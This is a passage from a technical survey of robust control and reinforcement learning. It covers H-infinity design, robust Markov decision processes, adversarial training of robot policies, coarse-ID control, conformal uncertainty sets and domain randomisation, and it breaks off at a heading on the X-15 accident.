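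Designing for γ = 2 reduces the worst-case amplification by 13 per cent and raises the average cost by 3.4 per cent. Designing for the smallest achievable γ reduces the amplification by 26 per cent but raises the average cost by 24 per cent. The average cost rises slowly at first because it is flat near its minimum, then much faster as γ approaches its limit. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) combines random noise and an adversary of limited average power in one problem. This problem reduces to LQR without the adversary and to H-infinity control without the noise, so a designer can choose a point in between.

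Critics often object that H-infinity control prepares for disturbances that may never occur. Tedrake accepts that worst-case designs can be conservative but denies that the people who use them are pessimists by nature. An engineer may find it easier to promise that a drone will stay up in gusts below 35 miles per hour than to state the probability of every pattern of wind. On this view, a worst-case design performs worse on average but spares the engineer from specifying a probability distribution, which is a worthwhile tradeoff when any distribution would be a guess.

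### Economists, entropy and risk

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed the method openly, titling a 2001 article "Robust control and model uncertainty", and applied the mathematics to decision-makers who distrust their own model of the economy. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture based on their work, contains the same game with θ in place of γ² and future losses discounted. It describes the adversary as a device for bounding how badly a given rule could perform if the true model lay within a certain distance of the approximate one.

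Hansen and Sargent measure that distance by relative entropy. Let φ be the probability density of the shocks in the decision-maker's model and ψ the density that the adversary substitutes. The relative entropy is the average of ln(ψ/φ) when shocks are drawn from ψ. It is zero if the two densities are the same, and larger when data would reveal the difference sooner. The adversary incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy. Shifting the mean of a unit Gaussian by w has a relative entropy of w²/2, so setting θ = 2γ² reproduces the game above. (QuantEcon's formulas leave out the factor of two, which only rescales θ.) In the worked example with γ = 2, the adversary now raises the variance of the shocks from 1 to 1.78 as well as shifting their mean by 0.19x, but the controller's gain is still 0.758.

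This penalty links doubt about the model to dislike of risk. For any total cost C, the most that the adversary can achieve after paying for its distortion is

θ ln E[exp(C/θ)]

where the average uses the original, undistorted model. The adversary reaches this value by making each outcome more likely in proportion to exp(C/θ). For large θ the expression is close to the average cost plus the variance of the cost divided by 2θ, so a controller that minimises it will accept a higher average for less variation. D. H. Jacobson had proposed minimising an exponential cost of this kind in 1973, under what became known as risk-sensitive control. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, trace the later work by Glover, Doyle and Peter Whittle that connected it to H-infinity design.

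For linear plants with quadratic costs, a decision-maker who trusts the model but dislikes variation acts exactly like one who is indifferent to variation but distrusts the model. The two interpretations suggest different ways to choose θ. Hansen and Sargent chose it by asking how often a statistician with the available data would mistake the worst-case model for the original. If the statistician would almost never make that mistake, the decision-maker is guarding against a model that the data have ruled out. This gives economists a test for excessive caution, which the H-infinity bound alone does not provide.

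### Uncertain transition probabilities

Much of reinforcement learning theory uses Markov decision processes, in which the plant has discrete states and each action sets the probabilities of the next state. Work on errors in those probabilities is older than H-infinity control. J. K. Satia wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem at Stanford in 1968 and published an article with R. E. Lave in 1973. The methods became practical about thirty years later, with Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

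Both replace the single probability distribution p for each state s and action a by a set 𝒫(s, a). The value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + λV(s′)]

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and λ the discount factor. The set can contain every distribution within a chosen relative entropy of the frequencies observed in data. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the inner minimisation reduces to a search over one number, so that robustness costs little extra computation. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, the standard algorithm took just under five seconds and the robust one just under nine.

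The equation is valid only if the adversary can choose each distribution independently of the others, a condition called rectangularity. Iyengar illustrates the problem this can cause with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Somebody draws one ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose there are between 20 and 40 blue balls, and consider a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red. The chance of winning is one third whatever the urn contains. A rectangular adversary, however, can assume 20 blue balls when computing the chance that the ball is not green, 5/9, and then 40 blue balls when computing the chance that a ball that is not green is red, 3/7. The robust equation multiplies these and values the bet at about 0.24, more than a quarter too low, because the adversary used a different number of blue balls in each step.

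*Robust Markov Decision Processes* attributes highly conservative policies partly to this independence between states. Allowing arbitrary links between the choices makes the problem intractable, so the paper proposes an intermediate model in which all transition probabilities depend on a shared set of uncertain factors.

How much reward a robust policy gives up depends on the problem. Iyengar generated random problems in which the decision-maker must choose when to stop, estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated record, and built uncertainty sets around them with confidence levels from 5 to 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less reward than the ordinary policy when the estimates were exactly right, but its worst-case reward was more than two and a half times the ordinary policy's. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few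 critical states, which would explain how the robust policy did so much better in the worst case while giving up so little otherwise. These were small, artificial problems, and Iyengar calls the results preliminary.

Iyengar credits the theory to economists working on ambiguous beliefs, among them Hansen and Sargent, and cites no work on H-infinity control. Some of robust control may therefore have reached Markov decision processes through economics, though the rectangularity condition comes from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, whose work belongs to decision theory. Nilim and El Ghaoui call their task a robust control problem, but their references are to decision processes and statistics. They also borrow a simplification they describe as common in robust control, letting an uncertain quantity vary over time when the problem with a constant quantity is too hard. Robust control thus contributed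 some ideas to a line of research that had begun independently.

### Adversaries that learn

In 2000 Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* brought the H-infinity game directly into reinforcement learning, citing the textbook by Kemin Zhou, Doyle and Glover. The method trains three functions together: a critic that predicts future reward, an actor that chooses the control input and a disturber that chooses the disturbance, w. The reward includes a bonus of γ²w² for withstanding the disturbance, which is the penalty on the adversary with its sign reversed. When an outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor moves towards the random variation it has just tried, and the disturber moves away from its own.

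They first tested the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are almost linear and the right answer is known. The learned controller and disturber came close to the Riccati solution. They then trained a controller to swing a pendulum up from below, using a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. With the mass tripled and the friction multiplied by thirty, the robust controller still succeeded, while a standard learner failed. On the original pendulum the standard learner needed fewer swings, so here too robustness reduced nominal performance. Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) applied a minimax criterion to a simulated five-link walking robot, which kept walking under disturbances that made the same planning method fail without the criterion.

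The idea spread more widely after *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks. The paper's method, RARL, trains a protagonist that performs the task and an adversary that pushes on chosen parts of the simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The algorithm improves the protagonist for some iterations while holding the adversary fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

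Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks against the same learning algorithm without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | No adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
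| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Across all the training runs, RARL had a higher mean reward than the baseline on the four tasks other than the pendulum. Its policies also kept more of their reward when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. A policy trained for the worst case cannot beat the true optimum for undisturbed conditions, so the gains of 7 and 8 per cent for the runner and the walker imply that the baseline must have stopped short of that optimum and that the adversary must have helped the search. The baseline also trained without any disturbances, so the comparison does not separate the effect of an adversary from that of more varied training.

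Pinto and colleagues state that they model the problem as H-infinity control. They cite Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard's book on the game formulation, Morimoto and Doya, Nilim and El Ghaoui, and a robust control textbook. This is clearly a case of transfer, but RARL leaves out part of the original method. In H-infinity control the adversary may use any disturbance but is penalized for its energy, and the Riccati equation shows whether a solution exists for a given penalty. In RARL there is no such penalty, and the experimenter sets a fixed maximum force for the adversary. Pinto and colleagues observe that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success, but they have no equivalent of the threshold at √2 to show when an adversary is too strong.

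### When adversarial training is itself unstable

Three years after RARL, the control theorists Zhang, Hu and Başar supplied the condition it was missing. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* applies RARL's alternating scheme to linear plants with quadratic costs and a penalty on the adversary, and shows that training can make the plant unstable even with exact gradients.

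The worked game shows why a starting controller must already satisfy the H-infinity bound, not just be stable. With γ = 1.6, the game has a solution with K = 0.875. Suppose training starts from the ordinary controller, with K = 0.618. A constant push of size w then produces a control cost of 3.62w² per step, while the adversary's penalty is only 2.56w². A larger push always increases the adversary's net gain, so there is no best attack, and an algorithm that keeps improving the attack will drive the loop to instability. Satisfying the bound in this game requires K to be above 0.80.

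In a one-dimensional example constructed by Zhang and colleagues, the starting controller is comfortably stable: without disturbances, it shrinks the error to 63 per cent of its previous value at each time step. Improving the adversary against this controller nevertheless makes the system unstable, even with tiny update steps. A starting controller that satisfies the H-infinity bound can also fail if the algorithm fully optimises each side before switching to the other. Once the adversary's response is fixed, the penalty on its energy use is subtracted from the objective the controller minimises. In their example, each unit of squared error then changes that objective by −12.6 instead of +1, before counting the penalty on control effort. The controller can therefore improve its objective by letting the error grow, and optimising it destabilises the plant.

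Zhang and colleagues avoid the instability by starting from a controller that meets the bound, computing the adversary's best response completely, and then moving the controller by one small step. They proved that this keeps the bound at every step and converges to the solution of the game. If the starting controller is stable but doesn't meet the bound, they first adjust it to lower its H-infinity norm. Morimoto and Doya had also started their linear experiment from a stabilising controller designed in advance, so the importance of the starting point was visible in 2000, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that later work on RARL overlooked both the instability and the condition that prevents it.

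In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer praises its examples but objects that few real systems are linear everywhere. This objection narrows the scope of the convergence proof more than it weakens the warning, because a scheme that fails on a one-dimensional linear plant with exact gradients has no general guarantee on harder ones. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe the corresponding problem in deep reinforcement learning. On systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and it can make the final policy less robust. They constrain training with a dissipation inequality, a tool from control theory that limits how fast a measure of stored energy may rise under a disturbance.

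Ordinary policy search has a related difficulty when the designer wants low average cost subject to an H-infinity bound. The LQR cost becomes infinite as a controller approaches instability, so small downhill steps never cross that boundary. But the cost stays finite at the H-infinity bound, so the same steps can cross it. In the worked game with γ = 1.6, a search that starts at K = 1 and minimises the average cost passes the limit of K = 0.80 on its way to 0.618, and the cost at the crossing is only 1.71. In their 2019 paper, Zhang, Hu and Başar minimised an upper bound on the average cost, which also stays finite at the limit. They proved that two methods, the natural policy gradient and a Gauss-Newton method, still keep every iterate within the H-infinity bound and reach the best controller. Both methods rescale the gradient using information about how the loop behaves. Zhang, Zhang and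 colleagues, in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, extended the approach to learners that only sample trajectories, and bounded the number of samples required.

### Errors that the adversary cannot imitate

Training with pushes can protect against a change in mass or friction because a suitable push would have the same effect. A heavier robot, for instance, moves as though a force were opposing its acceleration. Morimoto and Doya, and later Pinto and colleagues, tested their policies against such changes, but the benefit is less dependable than their results suggest. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports that training against a single adversary did not consistently make policies robust to changed dynamics, and that new adversaries could exploit the policies. Training against a randomly chosen member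 of a group of adversaries gave more robust policies.

Adding adversaries does not help with an error that none of them can reproduce. In the earlier delay example, the ordinary controller for this plant was on the border of instability when its actions took effect two steps late. The controller designed for γ = 2 has a higher gain and is unstable with the same delay, so planning for the worst disturbance has made the loop less tolerant of delay. This is consistent with the small-gain theorem, which guarantees the γ = 2 controller's stability only against errors with a factor below about 0.6. A two-step delay amounts to an extra disturbance of up to twice the size of the input.

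By 2025 some of the borrowing ran from machine learning to control. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, use deep reinforcement learning to solve the H-infinity game because the classical calculations are often complex and computationally demanding, and they apply the result to a quadrotor. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the link with risk-sensitive control to train a risk-averse learner against an imaginary opponent. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which still cites Morimoto and Doya, the adversary interferes with the learner's actions. Each adversary defines an uncertainty set, whether or not its designer describes it that way, so a quadrotor that withstands every gust in training may still fail if its motors respond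 more slowly than they did in simulation.

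## Measuring model error and designing for it: learned models and randomised simulators

Training against an adversary protects a policy only from errors the adversary can imitate, so a designer still has to decide which errors to expect. Some machine learning researchers fit a model to data and measure how far it may be from the truth. Others train a policy on thousands of simulated plants whose masses, frictions and delays vary at random. In robust control, an estimate of uncertainty is useful to a designer if it has the form the design method needs and covers what the model leaves out, and both approaches can be judged by the same standard.

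### Forecasts and uncertainty sets

A forecast is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be useless for control. In the shower example, the water reaches the same temperature within a minute whether it takes five seconds to arrive or eight, so someone forecasting the temperature one minute after a turn of the knob can ignore the delay and be right every time. But the delay determines whether the bather's corrections ever settle, which they do at five seconds but not at eight.

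Recht's *Small World Models* (2026) discusses a similar example by the control theorist Karl Åström, in which two systems look alike until they are put under feedback control. Recht suspects that such cases are rare and doubts that most small robots need sophisticated robust control, but he concludes that a model must include any delay and noise between a command and its effect.

In *Strategies for Uncertainty Modeling and Optimization Under Uncertainty*, NASA engineers Crespo and Kenny distinguish an uncertainty model for robust control from one for uncertainty quantification, the statistical study of how far to trust a computation. In their procedure, a design team looks for the worst combinations of errors and disturbances, accepting whatever simplifications control theory requires. A separate team then tests the controller on the best physics model available and estimates the probability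 of failure. The design team measures robustness by the smallest departure from the nominal parameters that violates a requirement. A controller can have a low probability of failure and still fail very close to the nominal parameters if the region of failure is small.

The way uncertainty is described can change the estimated probability of instability. In one example, the masses and stiffnesses of a mechanical system vary independently, which makes the coefficients of its equations vary together. The data contain no unstable cases, and a statistical model that keeps the coefficients linked gives a zero probability of instability, while a model that treats them as independent gives 23 per cent. An engineer who relied on the second model would give up performance to guard against systems that cannot exist.

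Crespo (2026), in *Robust Design in the Presence of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argues for describing random quantities with probability distributions and unknown but fixed quantities with sets of possible values. Wind gusts, for example, vary from one flight to the next, but the mass of a particular aircraft is a fixed number that the engineer may not know. Crespo therefore requires the probability of failure, taken over the random quantities, to stay below a limit for every possible value of the unknown ones. Treating an unknown fixed quantity as random can make a design too cautious or not robust enough. The engineer still needs judgement under either description, because the design is highly sensitive to the assumed set or distribution.

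### Coarse-ID control

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) presents coarse-ID (coarse identification) control, a method built around an uncertainty set learned from data. The plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), with unknown matrices A and B, and the aim is a low LQR cost.

The engineer first excites the plant with random inputs in N separate runs. The randomness matters because the engineer cannot separate A from B using data from an ordinary feedback loop, as Recht points out in *Reticulating Splines* (2026). If the controller always applies u = −0.1x, for example, a plant with a = 1.05 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.15 and b = 2, because in both the state shrinks to 95 per cent of its previous value at each step.

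The engineer then estimates A and B by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of squared errors in predicting each next state. The engineer also needs bounds, ε_A and ε_B, on the errors in these estimates. A theorem gives bounds that shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Alternatively, the engineer can use the bootstrap, which means simulating many new data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each, and measuring how far the new estimates scatter around the original ones.

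The last step is to design a controller for every plant within those bounds. An error in A or B acts like an extra disturbance, and the small-gain theorem limits how strongly the loop may respond to it. Dean and colleagues made the search tractable with a technique called System Level Synthesis, which optimises the closed loop's responses to disturbances directly and recovers the controller from them. They proved that the relative excess cost is at most

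5(ε_A + ε_B‖K‖)M

where K is the optimal gain and M is the largest amplification from disturbance to state in the optimal loop. The bound holds only if (ε_A + ε_B‖K‖)M is no more than 1/5. Unstable plants are easy to estimate, because they amplify whatever the engineer puts in, but they are hard to control. Heavily damped plants are the reverse.

They tested the method on a simulated plant with three states, each of which grows by 1 per cent per step if left alone and leaks slightly into its neighbours. Recht's *Coarse-ID Control* presents it as a toy data centre with three heat sources. The penalty on control effort is 1,000 times the penalty on error, which strongly favours saving electricity. If the fitted model puts one of the growth factors slightly below 1 instead of at 1.01, a certainty-equivalent controller will hardly cool that source, and it will overheat.

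Dean and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times with runs of six steps. After 60 runs, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, it often performed better than the robust controllers. The bootstrap overestimated the true errors by a factor of about two, but this made the robust controllers only modestly worse. If the uncertainty set is too large, the robust method's solver finds no solution, a warning that certainty equivalence doesn't give.

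The most practical finding came out of the tests by accident. A variant that guaranteed stability for the whole set but otherwise minimised the nominal cost did almost ten times better than the version with the performance guarantee. Dean and colleagues had not proved how much data this variant needs, but they noted that control engineers commonly work this way.

Recht compared these designs with model-free methods. On an easier plant, a mass pushed along a line, a single run of ten samples was enough to produce a nearly optimal certainty-equivalent controller. Policy gradient, which adjusts the controller directly to reduce cost, needed thousands of times as many samples. On the cooling problem, model-free methods remained far behind even with ten times the range of data. Least-squares policy iteration, which estimates the long-run value of actions, had done very well on the moving mass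 but did worse than random search here. These comparisons somewhat favour the model-based methods, because the plants were linear and the fitted models had the right form.

Coarse-ID control clearly draws on robust control. Dean and colleagues cite the literature on H-infinity control and structured uncertainty, and say that many of the method's principles were well established in the 1990s. They added modern statistics for finite data and a design method whose performance loss they could bound. Recht concedes that certainty equivalence seems to work quite well in industry, so the experiments do not imply that unstable control loops are widespread in practice.

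### When to trust the fitted model

Three of the five people behind coarse-ID control soon argued for the simpler method. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that if the errors in A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's excess cost is at most proportional to ε². The robust controller's bound was proportional to ε. Since ε shrinks like 1/√N, ten times as much data divides the certainty-equivalent bound by ten but the robust bound by only about three.

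A small model error ε makes the controller's gain wrong by a similar amount, but this raises the cost by only about ε² because the cost is smooth and flat at its minimum. The result also holds for LQG control, although Lee and colleagues show that, for fragile plants, the constant multiplying ε² can be very large.

This argument holds only if the controller is already close to optimal. Mania and colleagues stress that their guarantee requires a much smaller model error ε than the guarantee for robust control does, and that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate.

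Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with one unknown number, a:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The true a is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and the cost function again penalises effort 1,000 times as heavily as error. The certainty-equivalent controller, u = −0.042x, lets the error grow by about 0.8 per cent at each step. Suppose the data are compatible with any a from 0.95 to 1.07. A robust designer minimises the cost for the worst a in that range, while domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the range. The table gives the long-run cost per step for noise of variance 1.

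| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | 44 | unstable | unstable |
| Average over the range | 0.093 | 61 | 115 | 212 |
| Worst case in the range | 0.142 | 86 | 120 | 152 |
| Best possible if a were known | – | 44 | 112 | 152 |

If the estimate is right, the worst-case design has almost twice the cost of certainty equivalence. At the true value, its cost is only 7 per cent above the optimum, while certainty equivalence fails altogether. The average design does well in the middle of the range but noticeably worse than the robust design at the upper end.

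Results for the same plant suggest that the linear bound of 2017 was pessimistic. With a range of 0.02 either side of the true value, the worst-case design has a cost 7.1 per cent above the optimum. Halving the range cuts the excess to 2.2 per cent, which is closer to the squared rule than to the linear one. Fujinami and colleagues proved this more generally for a robust design that minimises the largest gap from the optimum. Its excess cost falls like 1/N, as does that of certainty equivalence.

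The three methods still differ in the factor that multiplies 1/N. For certainty equivalence and averaging, it is the sum of the contributions of all the unknown parameters. For robust design, it is the number of parameters times the largest contribution. With the 18 unknown entries of the cooling plant, the robust bound can be up to 18 times larger, leaving constants aside. Fujinami and colleagues believe the gap is real but have not proved it. In 500 simulated repetitions on that plant, averaging and robust design both stabilised it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and averaging then improved faster than robust design.

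The robust design is the safer choice when data is scarce and a slightly wrong gain can destabilise the plant. When data is plentiful, certainty equivalence performs at least as well and takes less computation. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when the designer can accept some risk at the edge of the range.

All these results assume that the true plant is one of the candidates. Suppose the controllers in the table receive their measurements late, which no value of a can represent. With a = 1.05, the worst-case controller becomes unstable at a delay of nine steps, while the average one stays stable until thirteen. As in the H-infinity example, the more cautious controller tolerates less delay.

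### Sets with guaranteed coverage

The error bounds in coarse-ID control come from a theorem about Gaussian noise or from simulations from the fitted model. Conformal prediction, which needs neither, measures any predictor's errors on examples held back from training. It then draws a region around each new prediction, large enough that regions of the same size would have contained most of the held-back answers. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) used this method to build uncertainty sets for robust design.

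Patel and colleagues consider an engineer who is choosing a physical design, such as the shape of a wing section, together with its controller. A neural network predicts the matrices A and B from the design's parameters. They used 1,000 example designs and held back 200 for calibration. To cover 95 per cent of cases, the engineer would rank the 200 prediction errors and take the 191st smallest as the radius of a ball around each new prediction. If a new design is drawn from the same population, its true matrices lie in the ball with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever the distribution of the errors.

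The guarantee holds on average over designs, so it can fail more often for an unusual group of them. It also stops holding if the engineer turns to designs unlike the examples. The "true" matrices in the examples are themselves estimates, which requires a further assumption. But the result has the form that a robust design method needs. An algorithm finds the plant in the ball on which the current controller performs worst, adjusts the controller slightly, and repeats.

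Patel and colleagues tested 1,000 new designs for each of five simulated systems. The table compares their method with H-infinity control at γ = 0.5. The excess cost is the median over cases where the controller was stable.

| System | Conformal: unstable | Conformal: excess cost | H-infinity: unstable | H-infinity: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 26.7% | 0.1% | 89.1% | not reported |
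| Load positioning | 7.2% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Pendulum on a rotating arm | 66.6% | 14.6% | 67.3% | 10.6% |
| Direct-current microgrid | 40.7% | under 0.1% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear plant | 55.5% | 24.1% | 53.4% | 553% |

The conformal method usually achieves a lower control cost when it works, but its failure rates are far too high for any real plant, and H-infinity control is much safer on the microgrid. A controller that stabilises every plant in a set cannot fail on a plant inside it. Patel and colleagues checked that their sets contained the true matrices about as often as intended, so most of the failures probably come from the design step. Some sets may be too large for any single controller to stabilise every plant in them. Even when such controllers exist, the algorithm has no efficient way to keep its search among them. Patel and colleagues consider this problem irrelevant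 to practical systems, which is hard to reconcile with the failure rates in the table.

### Training on random simulators

Domain randomisation doesn't require measuring the model's error. A researcher picks a range for each uncertain property of the simulator. At the start of each training run, or episode, the simulator draws a value from every range and usually keeps it until the episode ends. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise its average reward across all the draws. Venkataraman and Seiler's random changes to the controller's gain were a small version of this.

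*Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid robot, uses typical settings: action delays of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds, motors up to 5 per cent stronger or weaker than nominal, friction between 50 and 100 per cent of its nominal value, and random errors in the simulated sensor readings. Randomising the delay matters because many effects missing from a simulator, such as a sluggish motor, affect the control loop much as a delay does.

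A policy with memory can infer from the robot's recent movements which conditions it is facing and adapt to them, rather than just tolerate the variation. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained such policies to push an object with a robot arm in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017). The policies performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without any training on the real arm. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the randomisation ranges widened automatically as the policy improved, and a physical five-fingered hand solved the puzzle using a policy trained only in simulation.

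He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, date the method to 2017, when Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Simulation can also reduce the need for real data. A 2019 grasping system trained on randomised images succeeded in 70 per cent of real grasps. Training on 5,000 real attempts raised this to 91 per cent, comparable to an earlier system that had learned from 580,000 real attempts.

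Randomisation had limits from the start. In 2018 Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot to walk outside the simulator. They first had to improve the model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. A year later Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations for a robot's motors with a neural network fitted to measurements, after which policies transferred directly to the ANYmal robot, including one for getting up after a fall. In both cases the problem was unmodelled dynamics, which wider parameter ranges did not add to the simulator.

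*FADA* (2026) calls the method "now standard" in humanoid locomotion, but notes that broad ranges often produce overly conservative policies. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy in 4,096 simulations at once, raises the minimum delay from two to five time steps during training, and moves the policy to the real robot without further adjustment. He and Xu nevertheless describe the choice of ranges as "largely empirical". In one system they review, a language model proposes the ranges and the rewards, and the results match those of human designers.

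Some developers use wide ranges to avoid measuring the robot at all. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) varies joint properties by 50 per cent in either direction so that nobody has to model the motors before training. Others widen the ranges after a failure. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid's gait looked fine in simulation, but the ankles were too stiff, and the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The developers then added random bumps to the simulated ground.

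### What an average leaves out

Domain randomisation maximises average performance, so it can tolerate rare failures that robust control would rule out. This difference is partly hidden in LQR problems because an unstable loop has infinite cost over an infinite horizon, so a controller that fails on even a small fraction of the range has an infinite average cost. Robots train in short episodes with limited rewards, so a fall loses only a finite amount of reward. A policy that falls on 1 per cent of the simulated robots, and earns nothing on them, but earns 2 per cent more on all the others has a higher average than one that never falls. Some variants optimise performance on the worst part of the distribution instead, and adversarial training focuses even more on the worst cases.

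Rare combinations cause a related problem. Suppose a robot fails only if five independent properties all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges. The simulator will produce that combination about once in 100,000 episodes, too seldom to influence training much. Similarly, Recht notes in *Reticulating Splines* that engineers who considered only independent errors have judged unstable systems to be stable. Recht also asks what it means to sample the friction of a floor. A given floor has a particular friction, which the designer doesn't know. Domain randomisation treats that ignorance as chance, which Crespo warns against.

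In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) prove part of the missing guarantee for linear plants. They draw a finite sample of plants, start from a controller that stabilises all of them, and prove that a small enough step towards a lower average cost keeps them all stable. The proof uses the smallest of the step sizes that are safe for the individual plants. With infinitely many plants, that smallest step could be zero, so the result covers only the sampled plants, not the whole range they were drawn from.

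Yet the policies work on real robots, and an account of robustness has to explain why. One reason may be that randomising delays and motor strengths discourages fast, finely tuned responses that depend on an accurate model. Fujinami and colleagues regard robustness to models of the wrong form as a key reason for the method's success, but their theory assumes that the form is right, and they leave the question open.

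Hardware tests account for another part. Developers try a policy, watch it fail, change the simulator and train again, as they did with the stumbling humanoid, and the published robot is the result. Its success is evidence that training and testing together can find an adequate uncertainty set for one robot. It is weaker evidence that ranges chosen in advance would suffice for a new robot, and weaker still for an aircraft or a power plant, where developers can't let the system fail repeatedly in order to learn from it.

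The published evidence also has gaps. He and Xu graded the main claim of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, a field that includes domain randomisation. About 78 per cent of the claims rested on a comparison that isolated the effect of what was transferred. Only 8 per cent also came with a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

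### The older randomised methods

Control engineers had tested controllers on random plants long before 2017. Robert Stengel and Laura Ray estimated the probability of instability by simulation around 1990. In 2001 Mathukumalli Vidyasagar proposed designing for average performance over a distribution of plants, which is close to domain randomisation with a fixed distribution. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi's scenario approach of 2006 designs a controller to meet the requirements on every plant in a random sample, and bounds the probability that it will violate them on a new plant. By then, Calafiore, Roberto Tempo and Fabrizio Dabbene had written a textbook on randomised algorithms for uncertain systems.

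This literature adds to domain randomisation a calculation of how many random plants are enough. If a finished controller has a probability p of failing on a plant drawn from the chosen distribution, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of passing 688 tests in a row would be below one in a thousand. An engineer who sees 688 passes can thus be 99.9 per cent confident that the failure probability is under 1 per cent. The number of tests needed does not depend on how many parameters vary or how complicated the controller is. With 4,096 simulations and no failures, the limit falls to about 0.17 per cent at the same confidence.

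A controller must be tested on new plants, because it will look better on the sample used to tune it than elsewhere. The scenario approach corrects for this by accounting for the number of parameters the designer could adjust. Crespo and Kenny illustrate the correction with the smallest circle that encloses 24 random points. A circle has three parameters, and the theory guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, only that a new point will fall outside it with a probability of at most 38 per cent. A neural network has far too many parameters for such a bound to be informative, so its developers would have to rely on fresh tests.

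Even a perfect score on fresh tests measures performance only in the simulator. If the real motor has dynamics that no draw contains, the 99.9 per cent confidence does not extend to it. The older methods share this weakness, and Crespo and Kenny list others: repeated simulation takes a lot of computation, the distribution is often subjective, and random draws do not identify the worst combination.

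The citations suggest that machine learning researchers rediscovered averaging over random plants rather than taking it from control. He and Xu's history of randomised training begins with Tobin and mentions none of the control work on random plants. Fujinami and colleagues connected randomised training to that work in 2025, citing Stengel and Ray, Vidyasagar, and Calafiore and Campi, and basing their algorithm on Vidyasagar's approach. Recht points to a still older related method, the dual control of the 1960s, which also minimised expected cost over a distribution of parameters. Averaging over random plants was thus easy to reinvent, but the sample-size calculations have had less influence. The humanoid papers of 2026 describe their ranges in detail but justify them by the robot's performance, not by a bound on the probability of failure.

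## Learning systems that become unstable in the loop: adaptive control and imitation learning

The designs compared so far fix the controller before deployment. An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters while it runs the plant. An imitation learner stops learning before deployment, but it trains only on situations that an expert's actions produced, and its own actions then lead it into different ones. Either learner can fit its data closely and still destabilise the loop, because a small error changes what the plant does next and therefore the learner's next input.

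### The X-15 accident

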